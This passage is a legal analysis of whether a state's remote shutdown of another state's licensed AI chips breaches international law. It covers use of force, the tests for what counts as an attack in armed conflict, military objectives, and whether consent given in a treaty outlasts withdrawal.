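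Deaths alone cannot settle whether a shutdown is a use of force, because embargoes can kill people too. In January 2009, Russian gas stopped flowing through Ukraine for about two weeks during a price dispute, and parts of south-eastern Europe lost heating in midwinter. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other, and European governments treated the cutoff as a commercial and energy dispute. A lapse that disables a hospital's chips is closer to the gas cutoff than to a missile strike, especially if the hospital knew the expiry date and had State B's 12 months of notice to find other computers. A command that halts the same chips mid-shift gives nobody time to adapt, and if patients foreseeably die, State A would struggle to argue that this was not force.

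### When State B could respond in self-defence

Under Article 51 of the Charter, a state may use force in self-defence if an *armed attack* occurs. (An "attack" in the law of armed conflict has a separate test.) The ICJ reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest forms of force. According to CCDCOE's *Self defence*, only operations that seriously injure or kill a number of people, or significantly damage property, would undoubtedly qualify. France adds that force may fall short of an armed attack if its effects are limited or reversible. State B could plausibly claim an armed attack if State A destroyed $3 billion worth of chips, but not if State A paused them for a week and nobody was hurt.

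Opinions also differ on whether a cyber operation that causes grave harm without destruction can be an armed attack. The Tallinn experts split over a hypothetical operation that crashes the New York Stock Exchange. Some did not accept financial loss as the right kind of damage, while others thought the effects were catastrophic enough. Dutch government advisers suggested in 2011 that an operation could be an armed attack without casualties or damage if it seriously disrupted the functioning of the state. Schmitt expects governments to adopt this view, but considers the question open until enough of them do.

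The United States holds the unusual view that any illegal use of force is an armed attack, which allows the victim to defend itself by force. If State A is the United States, its own doctrine would therefore allow State B to invoke self-defence against any shutdown that counted as unlawful force, though State B's response would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

Those limits would make self-defence of little use to State B. Schmitt explains that a state may respond only while an armed attack is imminent or under way. Once the chips are destroyed, bombing State A's licensing servers would not restore them, and a punitive strike is not self-defence. State B would have a better case if State A had destroyed the first 20,000 chips and was preparing to destroy the rest. Even then, State B might protect the remaining chips by disconnecting them from the network, which requires no force.

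Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the parties would agree that measured "protective actions" that meet the treaty's requirements are neither aggression nor a justification for using force in response. These actions include cyber operations to sabotage AI development and military action to destroy AI hardware. State B could answer that it is no longer a party, or that the provision conflicts with the ban on the use of force, which is a peremptory norm. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void. Graham's drafters conclude that states cannot agree by treaty to let others use force against their territorial integrity or political independence, although the ban does not cover force to which the territorial state consents.

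### Whether holding an off-switch is a threat

Article 2(4) also forbids threats of force. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ said that declaring a readiness to use force is illegal if using it in the stated circumstances would be illegal. Threatening to let licences lapse is therefore not a threat of force if a lapse is not force, however much it alarms State B's companies. The threat could still be part of an unlawful intervention.

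Merely having the switch is not a threat either. The Tallinn experts thought that a threat must be communicated, openly or by implication, and that a state does not make one simply by acquiring the ability to harm another. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ did not accept that US military manoeuvres near Nicaragua's borders were in themselves a threat of force. State A's ability to stop the chips looks even less like a threat, because State B accepted it when it joined the treaty.

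If destroying State B's chips would be an unlawful use of force, threatening to destroy them also breaches Article 2(4), even if State A never does it. State A's president would make such a threat if she announced that she would burn out the chips unless State B rejoined the treaty within a week. A statement that State A will destroy the chips next Monday is also a threat, even without a demand.

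## Whether a shutdown is an attack in an armed conflict

If State A and State B are at war, State A's shutdown also has to comply with the law of armed conflict, often called international humanitarian law. This law limits how each side may fight, whoever started the war, so State A would have to obey it even if it was acting in lawful self-defence against State B. The strictest rules apply only to attacks, so whether they cover the shutdown depends on whether stopping a chip is an attack.

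### When the law of armed conflict applies

The law of armed conflict governs conduct that takes place during an armed conflict and is sufficiently connected to it, as CCDCOE's *Scenario 29* explains. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in a 1995 decision in the Tadić case that an armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other. Neither side has to declare war.

Under this definition, a lapse cannot start an armed conflict, because State A uses no armed force. A command that burns out 100,000 chips might start one. The Tallinn experts could not agree on whether Stuxnet's damage to Iran's centrifuges was enough to do so. State practice gives little support to the idea that merely pausing the chips could start an armed conflict. If the two states are otherwise at peace, State B will probably have to rely on the rules about sovereignty, intervention and the use of force,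 unless State A destroys the chips.

If the two states are already at war, for example over a disputed border, State B still has to show that the shutdown is connected to the war. This is easy if State A's generals asked for the shutdown to slow down State B's targeting software. It is harder if State A announced a year earlier that it would stop renewing licences once State B left the AI treaty, and would have done the same in peacetime.

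### Attack and armed attack

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, but Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt note in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that its main rules on attacks bind them as customary law.

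An attack under Article 49 is a type of military operation within a war, and the side that carries it out has to follow extra rules. A single shot at an enemy soldier is enough to qualify. Schmitt (2012), in *"Attack" as a Term of Art in International Law*, distinguished this from the *armed attack* that gives a state the right of self-defence. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* also notes that an operation can meet the Article 49 definition without being an armed attack.

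An operation can be violent because of its means or its effects, so a cyber operation that opens a dam and drowns people downstream is an attack. Lawyers widely accept that an operation is an attack if the attacker should reasonably expect it to kill or injure people or to damage or destroy objects. They disagree about whether a machine that is intact but no longer works counts as damaged.

### Three tests for a machine that stops working

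Israel and Denmark apply a damage test, which requires physical damage, injury or death. When Roy Schöndorf, then Israel's deputy attorney general, set out his government's position in 2020, he argued that states have never treated economic sanctions, electronic warfare or the seizure of property as attacks in themselves. For Israel, a loss of function counts only if physical damage causes it or is likely to follow from it, as when a power cut at a military airfield makes an aircraft crash. Denmark's 2023 position likewise counts the destruction that foreseeably follows when a military air traffic control system fails.

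Most of the Tallinn Manual experts thought that a machine is damaged if its owner has to replace physical parts to make it work again, and some of them would include cases where the owner has to reinstall the operating system or particular data. France criticized the manual in 2019 for relying on physical criteria. It considers an operation an attack if equipment no longer provides the service it was installed for, even temporarily. If the effects are temporary or reversible, however, the operation is an attack only if the adversary has to do something to restore the system, such as repairing equipment, replacing a part or reinstalling a network.

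The broadest approach is the functionality test of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Its position paper *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations during Armed Conflicts* (2019) counts any operation designed to disable a computer or network as an attack, whether the attacker uses a bomb or software. Costa Rica's 2023 position includes temporary and reversible disabling, and gives ransomware as an example. Ireland took a similar position the same year.

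The ICRC's supporters can point to Article 52 of the Protocol, which mentions the "neutralization" of a target alongside its destruction and capture. That would be strange if every attack had to cause damage. Israel could reply that neutralization is one possible result of an attack, as when artillery fire keeps troops off a bridge, but that not everything that neutralizes a target is an attack. Ireland makes the more practical argument that if disabling is not an attack, a state at war could shut down a civilian banking or electricity network without having to follow the rules that protect civilians from attacks.

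Governments lean towards the ICRC's view, but not decisively. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, identifies 24 states that mention the notion of attack in their published positions. Six take a restrictive view, twelve take a wider one, and the other six do not elaborate or want further study. The count depends on interpretation. New Zealand refers to "physical damage, including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean a permanent loss and class New Zealand as restrictive, but the CCDCOE lists it among the states with a wider view.

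The United States has not chosen a test for when a cyber operation counts as an attack. In 2016 it said that states should consider factors including the nature and scope of the effects and whether they are kinetic. On 22 July 2026 the ICRC was still urging governments at the UN to develop a shared understanding of how international humanitarian law applies to cyber operations, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026).

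### Applying the tests to the chips

| Test | Lapse | Reversible disablement | Permanent disablement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage (Israel, Denmark) | Not an attack | Not an attack | Attack |
| Repair (most Tallinn experts; France in a wider form) | Not an attack, unless State A also destroys the keys | Attack only if the operators have to repair or reinstall something | Attack |
| Functionality (ICRC, Costa Rica, Ireland) | Arguable | Attack | Attack |

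A lapse could count as an attack under the ICRC's wording if State A planned it to disable State B's computers. The difficulty is that an attack must involve "violence". Governments routinely forbid their companies to supply the enemy when a war begins, and nobody calls such a ban an attack, even when the enemy's machines stop for lack of parts. State B could argue that State A foresaw exactly when each chip would stop, but that seems a weak reason to treat a refusal to sign as violence.

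If State A lets the licences lapse and then destroys all the signing keys, State B has a stronger argument under the repair test. Chips built to Petrie's design would accept no other key, so their owners would have to replace them, and most of the Tallinn experts would look at whether parts need replacing. Under the damage test, the chips would count as undamaged, although they would never run again.

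The French condition does not fit reversible disablement well, because it is written for a victim that must repair its own system. State B's operators cannot sign a licence, so no ordinary repair would restart the chips. They would restart only if State A sent a second command. Read literally, the condition would mean that the shutdown was not an attack, because State A had left the operators nothing to repair. A court would probably avoid that result, but France has not said how its test applies when only the attacker can restore the system.

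All three tests count foreseeable physical harm. If State A remotely halts a hospital's chips for an hour and should expect patients to die as a result, the command is an attack even under the test that Israel and Denmark apply. According to the CCDCOE, Norway, Switzerland and the United States are among the states that count such foreseeable indirect harm.

### Which chips are military objectives

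Suppose State B's army rents 5,000 of the 100,000 chips to analyse drone footage, while banks, a hospital network and commercial AI developers use the other 95,000. If the shutdown is an attack, State A may direct it only at *military objectives*. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Everything else is a civilian object. The test is the same whether a company of State B or of State C owns the chips.

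The army's 5,000 chips easily qualify as military objectives. A cluster that trains a commercial model does not, even if the AI treaty was meant to prevent that training run. Klonowska and Schmitt explain that the military advantage must be more than hypothetical, so State A's fear that the model will one day strengthen State B's army is not enough. They add that a data centre does not become a target because a military model was trained there in the past. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that current work could make it one, for example fine-tuning a model that the army is using in its operations. The United States accepts a wider range of targets than most states, including industries that sustain a war economically, so it might treat a large AI business that finances State B's army as a target.

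Under the prevailing view, State A must treat a chip as civilian if it is unsure who uses it. State A may well be unsure. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even cloud providers may not know which services a given data centre supports.

When soldiers and civilians share a data centre, most lawyers regard the whole building as a military objective, but they disagree about whether an attacker must consider harm to its civilian parts. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, the United States and Israel do not count this harm if the attacker cannot hit the civilian parts separately. The ICRC holds that the attacker must still weigh the harm and try to reduce it.

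Unlike a bomb, a licence system can stop one rack of servers and spare the next, because each chip has its own authorization. State A therefore could not easily rely on the American and Israeli view, which concerns indivisible targets, to justify stopping all 100,000 chips. It would have to show that a selective shutdown would not work. It might be able to show this if the army's software moves automatically to whichever chips are still running, as cloud software often does.

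### Proportionality and precautions

State A must also refrain from an attack if it should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Stopping the 5,000 chips would give State A very little military advantage if State B's army could move its work to another data centre within an hour.

The harm that counts is death, injury and damage to civilian objects, including foreseeable knock-on effects. Klonowska and Schmitt give the example of a loss of critical medical services that affects people's health. They would not count customers' difficulty accessing their bank accounts unless it eventually led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Whether a loss of function counts by itself is unsettled. If it does not, State A could halt the 95,000 civilian chips along with the army's, and the halt itself would not count as civilian harm. A state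 that uses the functionality test to call the shutdown an attack should, to be consistent, also count each of those chips as damaged.

Under Article 57, State A must take feasible precautions before and during an attack. It must verify its targets, choose means that limit civilian harm, warn civilians if circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if the harm turns out to be excessive. An off-switch makes several of these precautions unusually easy, so State A would have little excuse for omitting them. It could warn the hospital network, leave the network's chips running, and restart any chip that it had stopped by mistake.

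State B must also take feasible steps to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks, which could mean moving the army's work onto separate chips. Klonowska and Schmitt cite South Korea, which built a data centre for its defence ministry. When North Korean hackers attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. If State B runs military and civilian work on the same chips, State A still has to count the civilian harm.

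### What protection remains if it is not an attack

Whether a shutdown is an attack matters most for a data centre with no military users. Under the functionality test, State A may not disable it even for an hour, while under the damage test it may do so if nobody is hurt and nothing breaks, subject to much looser rules.

If a shutdown is not an attack, the main rule that still applies is the duty in Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects in all military operations. How far the duty to distinguish military from civilian targets extends beyond attacks is less clear. Biggio and Kastelic say at one point that it applies to every military operation, but when they discuss a hypothetical operation that deletes a data centre's data without physical damage, they find that little more than the duty of constant care applies under the restrictive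 view. The United States also has a rule that could protect chip owners. Under that rule, an operation that seizes or destroys enemy property must be imperatively demanded by the necessities of war, even if it is not an attack. State B could argue that taking control of a chip from abroad amounts to seizing it, though no court has considered this.

Some objects are specially protected even from operations that are not attacks. Parties to a conflict must respect and protect hospitals, and must not render useless the things that civilians need to survive. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) argues that the rule on things civilians need to survive could now cover software that manages water supplies. If State B's desalination plants rely on some of the chips, State A must not shut those chips down to deprive civilians of water.

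### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres

In March 2026, a state at war struck a major cloud company's data centres for the first known time. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at several neighbouring countries. At the start of March, its drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third facility, in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting, according to WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Outages affected banks, payment services and delivery apps, but the disruption seemed to stay within the region.

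The lasting damage was worse than it first appeared. A second cluster of data centres in Bahrain failed in April, after most customers had moved their work elsewhere. According to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, AWS announced in September that it could not restore its Bahrain region or the data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Moffet and Travers report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

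Drone strikes are attacks under any of the tests, so lawyers have argued mainly about whether the data centres were military objectives. Iran claimed that the centres supported its enemies' military and intelligence activities. Klonowska and Schmitt found no public evidence that any army was using these buildings, and thought it unlikely that the United States would keep its most sensitive work there. If no army was using them or almost certain to do so, the strikes were unlawful. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to identify the centres' military role, but Klonowska and Schmitt rejected this reason because an attacker must establish a target's role before striking it. They declined to give a final judgment without more facts. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, thought it very likely that the infrastructure was purely civilian and the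 strike unlawful, according to Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare* (2026).

Moffet and Travers go further and call the strikes likely war crimes. They argue that even if armies had been using the centres, a strike might still have been indiscriminate, because explosives cannot hit only the military servers in a shared building. Their conclusion that the strikes were unlawful is reasonable on the public evidence. A war crime is harder to prove, because a prosecutor would have to show that the people responsible intentionally attacked civilian objects and had not mistaken them for military ones. The argument about shared buildings conflicts with the dominant view that military use makes the whole building a target, although it fits the ICRC's concern for the civilian parts.

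### A shutdown in place of a strike

The duty to choose less harmful means can favour a shutdown over a physical strike. If State A could have stopped the same computing remotely, it would have avoided burning buildings and endangering the people inside them. A pause would also leave stored data alone, although training runs would lose any unsaved work. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that, on the ICRC's view of shared data centres, an attacker would have to use a cyber operation against particular servers instead of a physical strike if the operation was feasible and gave the attacker the advantage it sought. Moffet and Travers draw a similar lesson from the Tallinn Manual, which treats a cyber attack on a mostly civilian data centre as indiscriminate if the attacker could have used a more focused cyber weapon.

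State A would have to use the off-switch instead of bombing only if the switch worked well enough. State B's engineers would be trying to defeat it, and State A might not be able to confirm from abroad that the army's chips had stopped. A commander could reasonably decide that a pause of uncertain length was no substitute for destroying a command centre. But if the switch had worked reliably in the first week of the war, State A would struggle to justify bombing the same data centre in the second week.

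Comparing a shutdown with a strike helps State A less when the data centre is purely civilian. Bombing it would be unlawful, and under the functionality test so would shutting it down. Under the damage test, State A could shut down a data centre that it was forbidden to bomb. That might save lives if State A would otherwise bomb it illegally, but it would also expose civilian companies to wartime cutoffs that they would not face if State A had only bombs.

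In peacetime, State A ordinarily has no right to bomb State B's data centres, so it cannot defend a shutdown by arguing that a strike would have done more harm.

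## Consent given in a treaty, and whether it survives withdrawal

In peacetime, State A's most natural defence of a disabling command is that State B agreed to it. State B joined a treaty that allowed other members to stop its chips, and a state cannot complain about conduct it has permitted. But State B has since left the treaty, so State A has to show that the permission still holds. State A needs the permission mainly for commands that halt or destroy chips, because only letting licences lapse may not breach any obligation.

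### What counts as consent

Under Article 20 of the ILC Articles on State Responsibility, if one state validly consents to a given act by another, the act does not wrong the consenting state as long as it stays within the limits of the consent. The consenting state keeps its sovereignty and its other rights, but it cannot rely on them against that act.

State B must consent before or during the shutdown. If it accepts the shutdown only afterwards, it waives its claim rather than consenting. Someone with authority to speak for State B must give the consent freely and clearly, and State A may not assume that State B would have agreed if asked. A ratified treaty easily meets these requirements.

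Fraud, error, corruption or coercion can make consent invalid, but State B could not escape the treaty by arguing that it joined only because it had no other way to get chips. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force. The governments that negotiated the Convention condemned economic pressure in a separate declaration but did not make it a ground for invalidity.

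Most disputes would be about the limits of the consent. A state that lets foreign airliners cross its airspace has not agreed to military transports. Consent to pausing chips does not cover destroying them, and consent to stopping a cluster that breaks the training limits does not cover stopping every chip in the country. Breaking a condition attached to the consent is less serious than exceeding its limits. A visiting army that fails to pay rent for its base owes the rent, but it does not become an occupying army. If the treaty requires 48 hours' warning and State A gives 12, State B can complain about the short warning, but its consent to the shutdown may still stand.

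It is less clear whether consent to an act extends to all its consequences. When the International Law Commission debated an early version of Article 20 in 1979, one speaker asked, according to the UN record, whether consent covered every consequence or only those that the consenting state could reasonably have foreseen. Article 20 does not resolve the question. If patients died because a halted chip had been assigning hospital beds, State B would say that it had agreed only to have its processors halted.

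State B's consent also covers only the system that the other parties disclosed to it. In *Part III* of a series on hardware controls, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a design in which rival blocs build security components for each other's chips. They advise against this for the processor that enforces the rules, because one bloc might exploit deliberate flaws in the licence mechanism to restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. A shutdown through such a flaw would fall outside any consent to the published design.

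State B can consent only for itself. If State C never joined the treaty, State B's consent is not a defense to any claim that State C has over the 40,000 chips its company owns.

### Why leaving would end the consent

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. Under Article 70(1)(a), leaving releases the state from any obligation to perform the treaty further, starting on the day the withdrawal takes effect. A duty to put up with shutdowns looks like exactly this kind of obligation. Once its 12 months' notice has expired, State B can say that State A has no more permission than if the treaty had never existed. (If State B did not leave properly, State A can argue that the treaty still binds it and that its consent still stands.)

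State B can also cite a case in which a state withdrew its consent to something far more intrusive. In the ICJ's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the Democratic Republic of the Congo complained about Ugandan troops on its territory. President Laurent-Désiré Kabila had let them in after he took power in May 1997, to fight rebels who were attacking Uganda from eastern Congo. In April 1998 the two governments signed a protocol agreeing that their armies would cooperate along the border. On 28 July, Kabila published a statement ending the Rwandan military presence and saying that this marked the end of all foreign forces in the country.

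Uganda argued that the statement concerned only Rwanda, and that Congo could not withdraw its consent without formally denouncing the protocol. The court agreed that the wording was ambiguous. But it held that Congo could withdraw its consent without any particular formalities, and had done so by 8 August at the latest, the end of a summit where it accused Uganda of invasion. Even before that, the consent had covered only operations against rebels in the eastern border area.

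The outcome of Congo's case against Uganda helps State B more than the judges' reasoning does. They held that Congo could withdraw its consent at any time because the consent was older than the protocol and did not depend on it. State B's consent does depend on the AI treaty, so State B probably could not have withdrawn it with a press statement while it was still a member. But State B does not need to rely on an informal withdrawal, because it has formally left the treaty, a step Uganda said Congo had not taken.

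### Why the consent might outlast the treaty

Article 70 applies unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), on which governments based the Vienna Convention, confirms that conditions set in the treaty, or negotiated when a state leaves, must prevail. An explicit clause would therefore put State A in a strong position.

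If the AI treaty has no such clause, State A would turn to Article 70(1)(b), under which the end of a treaty does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation that the parties created by carrying it out. State A would argue that the parties carried out the AI treaty by building licence checks into 100,000 chips and shipping them to State B. It would say that the power to refuse or cancel a licence came with the chips and should therefore last as long as they do.

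The rule fits completed transactions best. A state that handed over land or money under a treaty cannot demand it back just because the treaty has ended. The power to stop chips is different, because State A would be using it after State B had left the treaty, and State B would have to tolerate each new use. That would be further performance of the treaty, which State B has not owed since it left. State A can still stop the chips through the hardware, but it no longer has the right to, just as a lodger who moves out and keeps a key no longer has permission to come in.

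State A would have a stronger argument if State B had kept the benefits of the treaty without giving what it promised in return. For example, the treaty might have let members buy chips that nobody else could get, on the understanding that the licence checks would stay in place for the life of the chip. Some governments raised a similar problem in the 1960s, when they asked for a fair adjustment where only one party had performed a treaty. The Commission did not object to the idea, but it left the matter to good faith because each case would be different. Good faith might require State B to return the chips or pay for its advantage, but it is a weak basis for a power to disable them.

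The Commission explained that Article 70(1)(b) concerns the rights of states and not the "vested interests" of individuals, so private companies cannot rely on it. An owner in State B who claims a lasting right to run a chip, or a vendor who claims a lasting right to stop one, has to rely on a contract.

State A may already have disabled some chips by the day State B leaves the treaty. If it destroyed them within the limits of a valid consent, it has nothing to undo. If it paused them with a command, the pause continues, and State A needs another justification for it from that day.

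State A might also argue that State B consents again each time its companies ask for a licence, since states can consent through their conduct. In 1910, Vinayak Savarkar, an Indian revolutionary whom the British were taking to India for trial, escaped from his ship at Marseille. A French gendarme helped the British police catch him and take him back on board. France later demanded his return, but an arbitral tribunal held in 1911 that the arrest had not violated French sovereignty. However, the gendarme was an officer of the French state, while State B's chip operators are private companies. Their licence requests are also weak evidence of consent to a shutdown, because the companies are asking for their chips to keep running.

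If the treaty is silent, then, State B has the better argument, and its consent ends with its membership.

### Clauses that outlive withdrawal

Negotiators who want the consent to outlast withdrawal can copy the *sunset clause* found in investment treaties. The one in the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement covering foreign energy investors, protects existing investments in a state for 20 years after that state leaves. Many bilateral investment treaties have clauses with shorter periods. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty in January 2016. In 2017 the British oil company Rockhopper brought a claim over an offshore project that Italy had refused to approve, and in 2022 it won about €190 million. A committee annulled the award in 2025 on grounds unrelated to the sunset clause.

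Sunset clauses show that a state can bind itself for decades after withdrawing from a treaty. But they protect people who invested in reliance on the treaty, and the investors in AI chips are their owners. State B could therefore cite these clauses as a reason to keep the chips running.

Under Article 127 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a state that withdraws must still cooperate with investigations and proceedings that began before its withdrawal took effect. The Philippines left in March 2019, yet in March 2025 the court took custody of its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, over killings that allegedly took place while the country was a member. An AI treaty could similarly preserve a power to stop chips that had been used in an illegal training run before State B left. Article 127 offers no model for policing runs that State B starts after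 it leaves.

The *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* mentions a clause meant to apply after its treaty ended. Under a 1962 convention on nuclear ships, which never entered into force, operators would have remained liable for accidents for a certain period after the convention ended, provided a state had licensed the ship while the convention was in force. This liability was tied to a licensed machine, as a clause on AI chips would be tied to the chips. However, it made the operator pay for harm and did not let another state stop the ship.

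Guantánamo Bay shows that consent can last against a government's wishes. Cuba leased the bay to the United States in 1903, and under a 1934 treaty the lease continues until both governments agree to end it or the United States abandons the base. Cuba's government has objected to the base for decades and refuses to cash the rent cheques. But the 1934 treaty doesn't let Cuba withdraw on its own, whereas State B withdrew from the AI treaty as that treaty allowed. Cuba also argues that the United States imposed the original terms under military occupation, and no court has ruled on that. The lease has survived partly because American forces hold the bay, so its survival is poor evidence of what the law requires.

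Nuclear safeguards are a closer comparison, because the conditions attach to particular objects. Under agreements based on INFCIRC/66, a document of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors monitor specific reactors and materials, including some in India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Since the 1970s the agency has sought terms that keep safeguards on supplied items, and on the nuclear material produced with them, after the agreement expires. By contrast, the safeguards agreements that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires last only as long as a state remains a member. State A could therefore put its licence rights in a separate agreement that attaches to each chip. However, safeguards involve only monitoring, and a state that accepts them has not agreed to let a foreign government shut down its reactors.

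American law requires most US nuclear cooperation agreements to include a right to demand the return of supplied material and equipment if the other state explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement. In Resolution 1887, the UN Security Council encouraged suppliers to adopt similar terms. The buyer knows that the seller may ask for the supplies back, much as the buyer of a licensed chip knows that the licence may end. The agreement with India also requires a government that takes back its supplies to pay their fair market value, a protection that chip owners would want. But the other government has to hand the supplies over, and American agents may not take them if it refuses. With an off-switch, State A could disable the chips without waiting for State B to comply.

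### Article XV of the 2025 draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes a different approach to withdrawal. Under Article XV, a party may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, a formula also used in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must help the other parties certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move its covered chip clusters (any set of chips with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100s) to a place under control approved by the treaty's Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable. The paper acknowledges that a precedent for such measures was not readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

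Under this rule, State B would have to remove or destroy about 270 chips a day to clear all 100,000 in time. If it did so, State A would have nothing left to switch off, so it would not matter whether State B's consent survived withdrawal. If State B kept the chips, it would still have to remove or destroy them after leaving, because that duty fell due while it was a member. State A could then try to defend a reversible shutdown as a countermeasure meant to make State B perform that duty.

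A state that agrees to dismantle its chips does not thereby permit another state to disable them. Article XV requires State B itself to act, under the supervision of the other parties, and does not authorize any of them to send a disabling command. The ICJ made a similar distinction in the Congo case. In July 1999 the states at war in Congo signed the Lusaka Agreement, which scheduled the withdrawal of foreign forces for 180 days later. Uganda argued that Congo had thereby consented to the presence of Ugandan troops until then. The court disagreed, because Congo had accepted an orderly way to end the troops' presence without accepting that the presence was lawful. It made an exception for a border area in the Ruwenzori mountains, where a later agreement had expressly authorized Ugandan troops to stay.

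Paragraph 4 of Article XV comes closest to express permission. A state that has left "remains subject to Protective Actions", up to sabotage and military strikes, if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence. But the draft also provides for these actions against states that never joined, and a treaty cannot take rights away from a state that never accepted it. State B could therefore read the paragraph as a warning of what the remaining parties intend to do, rather than as its own consent. State A would answer that State B, unlike a state that never joined, agreed to the text. This answer is reasonable for a temporary halt, which is milder than anything on the draft's list, but much weaker for a military strike.

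### A survival clause, and how it would work

The mutual kill switches and shared licences in the draft's notes have no treaty language of their own. A clause that made consent to them outlast membership could read:

> For ten years after a Party's withdrawal takes effect, that State consents to any Party refusing, revoking or suspending the licence of any chip then on the register, if the Council has published a finding that the chip was used in training above the agreed limit. The State may not revoke this consent or obstruct the signals that give effect to it, but may refer the finding to arbitration. This consent covers only measures that a new licence can fully reverse. It does not cover chips registered for medical use, or any use of force.

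Some likely disputes show what it would and would not do:

| After State B leaves | Does the clause protect State A? |
|---|---|
| State B announces that it no longer consents | Yes, because State B gave up the power to revoke |
| A cluster of 10,000 chips breaks the limit and State A halts all 100,000 | Only for the 10,000 |
| State A halts the right chips, then destroys the signing keys | Not once the keys are gone, because no new licence can restart the chips |
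| State B buys chips that were never on the register | No |
| State B's engineers block the signal | State A may still send it, and State B is in breach |
| State C, which never joined, complains on behalf of its company | No, because State C has not consented |

The clause permits State A to refuse licences for chips used in illegal training, and a court might infer from this that State A must renew the licences of all other chips. State A would then lose its strongest argument, that it never had a duty to renew at all. Negotiators could prevent this by adding a sentence stating that nothing in the clause obliges anyone to issue a licence.

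State B would mainly challenge the promise not to revoke. It could argue that consent must exist at the moment of the act, so a state that changes its mind has at most broken a promise and owes compensation. This seems wrong for an ordinary breach of sovereignty. No government could rely on a treaty right of transit or a long lease of a base if the host could cancel its consent at will, and Article 70 expressly lets the parties decide what happens after exit. The Congo judgment also suggests that a treaty can make consent harder to withdraw, since the court took care to explain that Congo's consent did not rest on the protocol.

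The Council is a bigger weakness, because State B would no longer have a seat on it. A state that agreed to this would be accepting ten years of findings by former partners, some of them probably its rivals, and its chips might stand idle for months during arbitration.

### Advance consent to force

The clause excludes force because it is seriously doubtful that a state can consent to force years in advance. Cyprus has faced this problem since independence in 1960, when it signed a Treaty of Guarantee with Britain, Greece and Turkey. Article IV reserved to each of the three guarantors the right to "take action" if the constitutional settlement was upset and they could not act together, with the sole aim of restoring it. In July 1974, officers backed by the military government in Athens overthrew the Cypriot president. Turkey invaded five days later and cited Article IV.

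Article IV of the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee allowed "action" in Cyprus only to restore the settlement of 1960, but Turkish troops are still on the island. Cyprus has long argued that "action" does not include force and that, if it did, the clause would conflict with the UN Charter. The Security Council demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention but did not rule on the treaty. A state that accepted a vaguely worded right to "protective" measures against its chips would run the same risk that another state would use the right more broadly than it had agreed to.

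The African Union's Constitutive Act of 2000 is clearer. Article 4(h) allows the Union to intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity, but only if its Assembly decides to. Members knowingly consented to this, and the right applies only to members, who can leave on a year's notice. The Union has never used Article 4(h) against an unwilling government. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and said it would recommend intervention if the government refused to accept the troops. Burundi refused, and the Union's leaders dropped the plan the following month.

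Neither a treaty nor consent can override a peremptory norm. A government can still invite foreign troops in, because troops who enter with its genuine agreement are not using force against it. Lawyers disagree about whether earlier consent still counts when the present government rejects it. Some would uphold a clause like Article 4(h) if the parties wrote it clearly and apply it narrowly. Others require consent at the time of the operation, because signing away protection in advance would depart from a rule that allows no departure. Graham's drafters, who reject such treaty consent, are closer to the stricter view. The ICJ did not have to choose between these views in 2005, but it held that only self-defence could justify the Ugandan operations that fell outside Congo's consent.

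Even if State B's consent to having its chips burned out survived withdrawal, it would therefore be a weak legal basis for doing so, since State B would be objecting at the time and would no longer belong to the treaty. State A could argue that only the gravest uses of force, such as aggression, breach a peremptory norm, and not ruining processors in an empty server hall. Scholars disagree about how far the norm extends, but no court has accepted that argument for a standing treaty consent. Article XV of the draft agreement avoids this problem by requiring State B to remove or destroy the chips itself while it is still a member.

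## Necessity and anticipatory self-defence

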